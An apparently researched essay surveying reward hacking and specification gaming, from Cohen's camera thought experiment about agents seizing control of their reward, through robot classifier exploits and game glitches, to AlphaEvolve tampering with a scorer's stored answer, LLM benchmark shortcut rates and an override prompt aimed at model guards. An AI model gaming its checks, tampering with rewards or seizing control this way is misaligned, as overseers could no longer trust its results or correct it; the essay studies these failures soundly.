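The house robot comes across its faulty sensor by accident. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent might look for such opportunities even if every sensor worked. When people send the agent a large reward because they like something about the world, it has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

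Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal model*, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a *proximal model*, in which the reward equals the number the camera records. Both models fit the data perfectly because the two numbers have always been the same.

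The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, an agent that tries to maximize reward has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop people from interfering.

This case is a problem for the claim that whatever works in reality was intended. The agent runs a sensible physical experiment and correctly concludes that its reward comes through the camera. Its designers wanted it to care about the box, but it cannot learn that from the experiment.

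The full argument in the interview has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of gathering information.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.
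6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The claim that the agent would adopt the proximal model requires only the first four assumptions, while assumptions 5 and 6 are needed to conclude that people would lose control. Cohen grants that some of the first four can fail. A chess program would probably never consider the proximal model, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that checks who won. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little reason to give up any of them for an experiment. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

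One interviewer suggested covering the camera with paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it. Many such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

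Alex Turner raises a more basic objection in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward shapes an agent's habits during training but that the agent does not usually come to value the reward itself. If a robot gets reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever in the robot recognises rubbish and picks it up. Cohen answers that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation.

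This answer shows that such an agent must pay attention to the signal, but it doesn't quite show that the agent would want a signal it had faked. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything else and still refuse to take it. Turner and Cohen disagree about what advanced agents will want, and neither has settled the question. The simpler point about evidence holds despite the objection, because the box and the camera always agreed during training, so the rewards could not show which one the designers cared about.

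### Success classifiers on physical robots

A robot that trains on hardware needs some automatic way of telling when it has succeeded. Engineers often use a *success classifier*, a network that looks at camera images and estimates the probability that the task is complete. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, describes using the logarithm of this probability as the reward:

r(s) = log p(e|s),

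where e is the event of success and s is what the robot observes. Training then looks for states that the classifier rates as successful, and some of these may be failures that fool it.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that policies can learn to exploit a classifier in this way. Preventing this completely would require examples of failure from across the whole range of possible states, so the paper's method instead asks the user to label a modest number of states during training. *SERL* describes a method that adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's data as a failure and retrains the classifier after each round, which makes a state that fooled the classifier once less likely to fool it again. Because this also labels the policy's real successes as failures, the method relies on examples of success from people so that the classifier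 can still recognise them.

Other teams try to anticipate the mistakes. *PAKT* (2026) describes classifier training data that included about 3,000 failures and 1,500 successes for each task. The team deliberately included near misses, such as incomplete insertions and, for a task with computer memory modules, contact with the wrong slot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that for some tasks the team recorded additional false positives and false negatives to improve the classifier.

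These precautions show that engineers expect camera classifiers to make mistakes that matter. They are weaker evidence of how often physical robots learn to exploit those mistakes during training, because the papers describe the risk and the remedy but don't document a particular exploit.

Even without exploitation, measurement errors can be large. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a program that detected whether a real robot had folded a sock, based on features such as the sock's shape and area. Its false positive and false negative rates were around 20 per cent. A classifier trained on 200 human demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled robot attempts was still wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

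Suppose a robot folds the sock in 10 of 100 attempts, and the detector is wrong 20 per cent of the time in each direction. It will count 8 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures as successes, so the robot appears to succeed 26 times. If engineers choose among many policies by this count, they will tend to favour the ones whose failures look most like folded socks.

### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how training exploits a camera-based reward and then checked the result on a physical robot. The robot had to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres, with the upper drawer already partly open. They started with a policy that had learned the task without a camera-based reward and trained it further in simulation. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames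 of a robot's attempt. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if it failed at the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. Over five training runs in simulation, Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. The control raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

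Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a physical robot arm, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies' rates of wrong-object failure differ by 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Success on hardware rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent with the Robometer training, and anyone who looked only at that rate would have approved of the training. The researchers found the fault only because they also counted failures involving the other drawer.

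Robometer had also looked reliable, but it could barely tell successful attempts from wrong-object failures. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt by the original policy in simulation, it scored the successful one higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, that figure fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The overall figure stayed high because most failed attempts made little progress with any drawer and were easy to recognise.

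This also explains why success and failure rose together. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far better than the feeble attempts that made up most of the original policy's behaviour, so training replaced some of those attempts with successes and others with wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and could pick up a decoy instead. They predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks in only one of three cube arrangements. In that arrangement the rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent, and in the other two the failures disappeared.

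The drawer experiment is close to a documented case of a robot exploiting a camera in a physical laboratory, but the policy learned the behaviour from rendered images in a simulator. The physical trials show that the behaviour carries over to a real robot. Layzell's radio is still the clearer example of a search that exploited a measurement while running on hardware from the start.

### A simulated sensor fault

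A robot's sensors can fail in ways that depend on how it moves. Legged robots carry an *inertial measurement unit*, which measures acceleration and rotation and can *saturate*, or reach the limit of its range, in a hard impact. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) models such a fault in Ant, a standard simulation of a four-legged robot. The robot received a bonus when its contact force and forward speed were both high. In a second simulation, a running robot received a bonus for a fault in its optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from images. This fault occurred when the robot's front tip was low and its speed was high.

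The researchers ran each experiment ten times and recorded both the observed return, which included the bonus, and the true performance, which left it out. Agents given standard training learned to trigger the faults and collect the bonuses, and did worse at the intended task as a result.

They also tested a safeguard that checks surprising experiences before learning from them. The program predicts how the policy would develop with and without the new experience, scores both predicted policies using its existing estimates of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. With this safeguard, the robots performed about as well as robots trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data free of exploits. In the robot simulations, this data came from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the faults.

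The experiments show what training does when a sensor fault raises a robot's score, but not how often real sensors fail this way, because the researchers wrote these faults into the reward themselves. The experiments also depended on calculating true performance directly from the simulated state. On a real robot, researchers would have to measure it with another instrument.

### The physical state as the reference

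People who want to keep physical reality as the reference can fairly reply to all these cases that the physical state matters, not the reading. The gripper was not holding the object, the sock either was or wasn't folded, and the middle drawer stayed shut. A misleading camera doesn't change any of these facts, so it is no argument against using them as the standard.

This account correctly describes what engineers mean by success, and it explains why everyone agrees that the gripper failed. In Everitt and colleagues' model, likewise, the true reward depends on the state, and corruption affects only the observed reward.

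But nobody can check a policy against the physical state directly. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, an essay on rewarding systems for what they observe, points out that many different states of the world can produce the same camera image. An entirely black image, for example, shows almost nothing about whether things are going well. To find out which state has occurred, engineers need a second measurement, which should not be one the policy was trained to optimise. Measuring how far the middle drawer has moved would be a good check on Robometer, because a policy cannot increase that distance by opening the upper drawer.

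A second measurement helps only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong. In *Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a physical robot learned to insert a peg, and two independently trained success classifiers guarded against false positives. If each of two classifiers wrongly accepts 20 per cent of failures and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 4 per cent. If both are wrong about the same images, the figure remains 20 per cent. Requiring both to agree can also reject more real successes, up to 40 per cent if each classifier misses 20 per cent.

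Reward models that judge from camera images can make the same errors. When Luo and colleagues replaced Robometer with another reward model, RoboReward-8B, wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points, about as much as with Robometer, so either model would have been a poor check on the other. Changing Robometer's input did work. The researchers rendered each attempt again with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, so that opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. On the physical arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 per cent.

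The second measurement also has to stay out of training. *RoboCat* (2023), a system that controls several kinds of robot arm, used an automatic detector to judge success during training, but people counted the successes in the final evaluation. If the detector mistook some failures for successes, the system might have learned to produce those failures, but the human count could still reveal the problem. That protection weakens if engineers keep testing new policies and retain the ones people rate highest, because this also favors policies that benefit from the raters' mistakes.

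Choosing a second measurement also means deciding which part of the physical state matters. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot washing a cup. The robot may make every movement correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test. A camera could check for visible dirt, and a laboratory swab could check for bacteria. If the cup passes one test and fails the other, both results may be accurate, and the cup's physical state does not determine which test matches what the designer meant by "clean".

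## Cases with no physical reference: games, software and mathematics

Many AI systems work on tasks that have no physical version, such as those involving video games, computer programs or theorems. Researchers can't run the sim-to-real test in these fields because there is nothing to try on hardware. They still find exploits and mostly agree on which solutions are exploits, so they must be comparing the solutions with something other than the physical world.

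### Games that ignore the laws of physics

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The agents earned rewards for hiding or finding, but none for using the objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were barricading themselves in. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the barricades. Later, seekers brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter.

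Dharna and colleagues quote the team's explanation of this "box surfing". Agents in the game move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are off the ground. On the floor, that force is a reasonable substitute for legs or wheels. On top of a box, a real seeker could push only against the box, which would send it backwards. Box surfing would therefore fail in the physical world, and the team also regarded it as unintended.

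The two verdicts sometimes differ. In an early version of the playground, which had no outer boundary, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. A person could do much the same with a light screen in a very large field, but the researchers stopped this behaviour by enclosing the playground and penalising agents that left it.

Many intended moves in games are physically impossible. In the strategy game StarCraft II, Protoss units have shields that regenerate after damage. No real soldier has such shields, but a player who plans around them is playing well. If people judged game strategies by whether they would work in real physics, they would have to reject much of what the designers deliberately included.

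Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) used StarCraft II for a benchmark in which a separate learned policy controls each unit in a small battle. They gave the policies an extra reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The policies learned to leave Protoss enemies alive, let their shields recover and damage them again. In early experiments without this extra reward, the units learned to run out of the area in which the policies controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over the fighting. Scores rose, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they watched the battles.

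The researchers objected because they wanted to train policies that could fight, and these policies had learned to leave the fighting to the game's built-in AI. They changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. Neither physics nor running the policies in the actual game can settle whether this was an exploit. The policies were already running in that game, and their reward rose because the built-in AI fought well.

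Games have one advantage over physical laboratories, in that the program keeps a complete record of the true state. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained in 2024 to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than earlier methods had led researchers to expect. But the agent was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. While the agent hallucinates, every monster's appearance changes at random at each step. Often a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, which was enough to earn the reward because it depended only on the displayed symbol.

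This resembles the gripper that only appeared to be grasping an object. A camera cannot record everything about a real gripper, but NetHack stores the identity of every monster, so the programmers could have checked that record instead of the display.

### An agent trained inside a copy of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) wanted to know whether a policy trained in a learned copy of a game would work in the game itself. As Dharna and colleagues recount, they used VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom in which agents learn to play from the pixels on the screen. The system had three parts:

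1. A network called V compressed each frame of the game into a short code.
2. A second network, M, learned to predict how the code would change from one moment to the next.
3. A tiny controller, C, chose the actions. An evolutionary search adjusted C to earn a high score.

In the experiment that produced the exploit, C trained entirely on M's predictions, without playing Doom, and earned a high score in the predicted game. During some runs the monsters never fired, because C had found a way of moving that kept M from predicting a fireball. Even when a fireball began to form, C's movements made it disappear.

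Moving about does not extinguish fireballs in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy of this kind looks good in the learned copy but fails in the actual game, usually because it reaches situations unlike M's training data, where M's predictions are wrong. They add that their design made the exploit easier to find because C could read M's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. C could therefore search directly for movements that disrupted M's predictions.

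This fits the definition of model exploitation, with the learned copy and Doom as the two transition models. The reference environment, Doom, is software. Singh's reference for learned robot simulators was also software, but it imitated a physical robot. Doom's monsters and fireballs don't imitate anything physical that the game could be checked against.

Doom has priority over the learned copy because Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to predict Doom and wanted an agent that could play Doom. If a company released the copy as a game of its own, moving in ways that put out fireballs might be a good technique, and it would no longer matter that the same movements fail in Doom.

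### Programs that pass their tests

A coding agent is a language model that writes and edits software, usually with access to a computer where it can run its code. Developers often score its work with automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The program already runs on a real machine, so moving it to another one reveals little. The natural reference is the user's data that the program will have to process and the existing code it will have to work with, and the tests are a sample of these.

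A sample can leave out a lot. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic scorer selects which to keep. One task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and column had exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For the competition's grid, with n = 2025, this gives 2,112 tiles, while an easy construction uses 4,048.

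The team asked for a program that would work for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal for every perfect square and erratic for other values. Since 2025 is 45², such a program tiles the competition's 2025-by-2025 grid optimally, but it might tile a 2,000-by-2,000 grid poorly. The program used no trick, and its test results are the same whichever grid it is used on, so whether it does the job depends on which grids the user has.

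Perfect scores in research can mislead in the same way. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry and checked for apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a scoring defect.

Other programs interfere with the test. Alex Novikov, who worked on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, described several to Dharna and colleagues. Some returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones, and others changed variables outside their own code. In one case the search found where the scorer kept the correct answer in memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match. This is close to what Dullien means by exploitation, since the computer did something its programmers never meant it to do. The exploit worked on real hardware, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted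 the problem solved, because an unsolved problem has no stored answer to change.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that AI agents can get near-perfect scores on some of the main agent benchmarks by hacking alone. Roth, Samanta and colleagues measured how often language models take planted shortcuts. They gave 12 models text-based games and a small file system of the kind coding agents use. Depending on the game, the files might contain the solution, the game's source code with a bug in it, or the instructions given to an opponent. The table gives the share of three-game runs in which a model used a shortcut at least once.

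| Planted shortcut | Average over 12 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Insert text into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

In a separate experiment with five models, Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models then used the shortcuts more often. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. A model that behaves well on easy tests may therefore behave differently on a user's harder problems.

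These figures come from games with planted files, so they do not show how often coding agents cheat on tests at work. They also depend on a list of forbidden actions the researchers drew up in advance. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model ignores the contents. In an ordinary programming job, a user would be annoyed if an agent rewrote an existing function because it hadn't looked through the files. Only the user's purpose makes reading files cheating in Wordle and good practice at work.

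A test environment is also part of the world, so actions taken in it can have consequences outside the test. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published an account of AI agents that had reached an outside company's systems during an evaluation.

### Numbers that are almost equal

AI systems also find exploits in mathematics, which has no users' inputs to sample and no game engine to consult. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was a question of the mathematician Paul Erdős about convex polygons, which are polygons without dents. The team asked for one in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao (2025), one of the paper's four authors, writes that the first checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in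 almost the same place.

An invented octagon shows why this works. Its corners lie on a circle one metre across, four on the left side and four on the right, with each group a billionth of a metre wide. From any corner, the distances to the four on the other side differ by at most a billionth of a metre, so a checker with a looser tolerance than that will accept the octagon. But at most two points on a circle can be at any given distance from another point on it, so no corner has even three others at exactly the same distance.

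The team changed the score to penalize very short sides heavily. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner had four. Nobody needed a physical polygon to see that the earlier solutions were wrong, because the question was about exact distances and the checker had used approximate ones.

Even a problem that is easy to picture physically may not have a physical reference. The *moving sofa problem* asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, but a shape could fit at every listed position and still pass through a wall between positions. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 per cent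 of the largest possible area, which is about 2.2195.

A carpenter could build the sofa and push it round a real corner, but the calculation is a better test. If the corridor were meant to be a metre wide and the builder made it one millimetre too wide, a sofa with 0.2 per cent more area would fit. That error is ten times as large as the difference in area between AlphaEvolve's sofa and the best one.

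Exact calculation is a better safeguard. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a new bound on how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. AlphaEvolve searched with floating-point numbers, which computers round. The researchers then converted the solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything. They could not write the formula's logarithms as fractions, so they rounded each one in the direction that kept the bound valid.

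Georgiev and colleagues also report a case where a running program differed from the abstract problem it was meant to represent. Three guards stand before three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind them. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees the $110, but it earned only $83 on average because its convoluted questions confused the cheap language models playing the guards. After rewording the questions several times, AlphaEvolve arrived at a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to answer truthfully, which earned the full $110.

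In the puzzle as written, the liar would keep lying whatever anyone ordered, so the override message guarantees nothing. The first strategy is therefore better in the puzzle, although the override message is better in the program meant to run it. The reference here is the written puzzle, not the running program as it was with Doom, because the language models were only there to act the puzzle out.

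### Proofs that a checker should not have accepted

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program called the *kernel* checks the proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 in which the "apply?" command could report success even though no complete proof had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

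*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints a suspicious proof by the same model for a 1997 Putnam competition problem. It is laid out as an ordinary proof by induction, but at the crucial step it runs several commands that fail and then falls back on "apply?". Lean accepted the file, and the researchers' audit flagged it as a potential exploit.

The proof did succeed in the software people were using. If the running program were the reference, as it was with Doom, the proof would have been valid until the developers fixed the bug. Mathematicians wouldn't accept that, because people use Lean to find out what follows from the axioms, and a bug in Lean doesn't change what follows.

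Stricter checking can rule out this kind of exploit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the theorem that was set, uses only permitted axioms and passes when the kernel rechecks it from the beginning. The first two conditions address a risk described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), that agents able to edit proof files may weaken the theorem, leave a gap in the proof or add a convenient axiom. The result still depends on trusting the kernel, Comparator's own code and the sealed-off environment in which it runs.

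AlphaEvolve's work on *Kakeya sets* produced valid results that have no physical counterpart. A Kakeya set is a set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want such sets to be as small as possible. One of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions uses p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for certain prime numbers p. With p = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The team checked such formulas by computer for several primes, and another AI system, Deep Think, wrote proofs for them. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The validity of the result does not depend on any tolerance or bug.

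But a correct proof can still prove the wrong thing. The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether somebody translated the original problem into that statement correctly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and the computer could prove that 398 of these pointed to real defects.

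Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, which can change a problem's meaning unnoticed. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N, without making an exception for zero. Every sequence has period zero by Lean's definition, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them.

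A system that proves such a theorem has broken none of Lean's rules. Its proof would pass Comparator and any logician would accept it, but it doesn't answer the original problem because the written requirement was wrong, as it was with the upside-down Lego block.

### Was physical reality ever meant to judge these tasks?

Someone who trusts the sim-to-real test can fairly reply that these cases don't count against it, because they use the physical world as the reference for robots and never proposed to judge StarCraft or a theorem by it. The reply is correct for robots, since a walking robot has to walk on a real floor even though games and proofs have no physical reference.

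The reply does not explain why the physical world should be the final standard for judging robots. The final standard for a learned copy of Doom is Doom itself, so the reason cannot simply be that the reference is physical. Doom is physical in the sense that it runs on a real computer, but that cannot be what makes it the standard, because the learned copy and the faulty version of Lean are physical in the same sense.

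People often train or test a system on a substitute for the thing they care about, such as a simulator, a learned model, a set of tests or an approximate calculation. If a solution gets different results on the substitute and the original, the result on the original is the correct one, and this general principle covers all the cases above. Physical reality is the reference for a robot simulator because engineers built the simulator to predict how a physical robot behaves and want that robot to do the work.

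The principle settles only disagreements between a substitute and its original. It does not help with the StarCraft units that left the battle to the built-in AI, because those units were already playing the real game. It also requires somebody to identify the original. That is easy for Doom, which is a single program. It is harder for a coding agent, because some of the inputs and code its program will have to work with do not exist yet when the tests run. Somebody has to decide beforehand what range of them the program should handle.

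## How engineering standards and law define the conditions that count

No engineer has seen all the roads and weather an automated car will meet, so industry standards call for engineers to write down, before testing, the conditions in which the car should work. European law on AI and on vehicle emissions takes a similar approach. All of these rules call for success in the specified conditions, not just somewhere in the physical world.

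### The operational design domain

An automated driving system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which engineers design it to work. The usual source for the term is J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes an earlier edition, in which the conditions may include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a set geographical area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

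J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The joint edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, explains what happens when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). A level 3 system does all the driving within the ODD, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Only level 5 has an unlimited ODD, and even then the standard covers only publicly accessible roads.

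ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) specifies how to write an ODD. If a system can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, its ODD should give that figure, because an ODD that just lists "rain" covers rain of any intensity. Conditions can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may drive at up to 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain.

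ISO distinguishes the ODD, a specification of the vehicle, from the *target operational domain*, which describes where the vehicle will work. A shuttle designed for light rain may run in a city that has cloudbursts. It then has to detect when the rain is too heavy and either hand over to a person or stop safely. ISO therefore calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not start. Safety guidance from the University of York calls for similar evidence. It adds that developers who can't show that a vehicle is safe in the conditions they have defined may need to narrow them.

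An operational design domain (ODD) can determine whether a surprising solution counts as a failure. Suppose a car that has learned to steer by lane markings alone drives well on a motorway with fresh paint but drifts out of its lane on a back road with worn paint. Both roads are physical, but if the ODD covers only well-marked motorways, steering by the paint is an ordinary design choice. If the ODD also covers back roads, the car has failed, and engineers who had tested it only on motorways would have good reason to distrust the test scores.

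Different parties may set different limits on a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). ISO leaves the limits to the manufacturer, who might accept up to two minutes of heavy rain. But a city council buying a driverless service can write its own ODD into the contract. If the council includes the old town's cobbled lanes and the manufacturer excludes them, a trial there will show how the vehicle behaves, but not which ODD should apply.

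### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, covers too many kinds of system to list operating conditions for each, so it relies on two broader terms. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Commission's text of *Recital 65* explains that foreseeable behaviour means behaviour a provider could readily predict.

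Suppose a company sells software for reading hospital scans from one make of scanner. Reading those scans is its intended purpose. If a busy hospital also feeds in scans from an older machine, it is misusing the software, but the company should have foreseen this.

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Before release, they must also test each system against measures and thresholds they set in advance to suit its intended purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, so even a real-world trial depends on a description of what the system is for.

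Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the Act, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. For machinery, including industrial robots, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the amended text, in which the two definitions are unchanged.

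Whose intentions count is less clear when a product has many uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose. Article 3 of the Act refers to the provider's intentions. But DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, writes that users define the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, because users decide what to do with them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* puts more weight on the provider. It reads the draft as classifying a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, documentation and marketing. The draft is not binding, so the question remains open.

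### Exhaust that was clean between 15 and 33 °C

In a dispute over diesel cars that did not involve AI, the parties disagreed about which of two physical references applied.

EU Regulation 715/2007 limits the nitrogen oxides that new cars may emit. At the time of the dispute, authorities approved each model with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car ran four urban cycles and then one extra-urban cycle. The regulation also prohibits *defeat devices*. A defeat device is a design element that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions reasonably expected in "normal vehicle operation and use".

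The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GSMB Invest* (2022) concerned a Volkswagen Caddy that an Austrian company had bought in 2011. Diesel engines can reduce nitrogen oxides by sending part of the exhaust back through the engine to burn again. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the Caddy's software did this fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Outside those conditions, recirculation fell steadily to zero and emissions rose above the legal limits. *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), the Court's press release on this case and two related ones, gives the same temperatures and adds that Volkswagen had introduced the temperature window in an update meant to replace earlier, illegal software, and that the German authority had approved the update.

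The seller argued that "normal use" meant the conditions of the approval test. The temperature window included those conditions, so the car complied by this standard. The Court held instead that normal use means real driving conditions that are usual in the EU. All sides accepted that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal there. The Court also cited a related rule requiring manufacturers to show that part of the exhaust treatment warms up quickly after a start at −7 °C, so the legislators evidently expected the emission limits to apply in the cold. The Court ruled that software of this kind is a defeat device.

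The case partly supports preferring road tests to laboratory tests, because the laboratory cycle was a stand-in for driving, much like a simulator. But the car would presumably also have passed a road test on a lowland motorway in July. Road driving exposed the problem only at temperatures and altitudes outside the window, and these counted because they were part of normal use. The Court worked out what "normal" meant from the wording of the regulation and its aim of improving air quality, and did not require clean exhaust in every physically possible condition.

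The case also shows why it matters whose intentions define an exploit. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the temperature window deliberately, so the software worked as they intended. It was an exploit relative to the intentions of the legislators, who wanted cars that did well in the approval test to have low emissions in ordinary driving.

The Court settled the standard but left some of the facts to the Austrian court. The seller said that the software measured the temperature of the air entering the engine, which is on average 5 °C warmer than the air outside. If so, full recirculation continued down to 10 °C outside and fell to zero only at −5 °C, so at freezing point it would be a third of the full rate. The seller also put Germany's average annual temperature at 10.4 °C. An average so close to the 10 °C threshold suggests that the software would still have reduced recirculation for roughly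 half the year.

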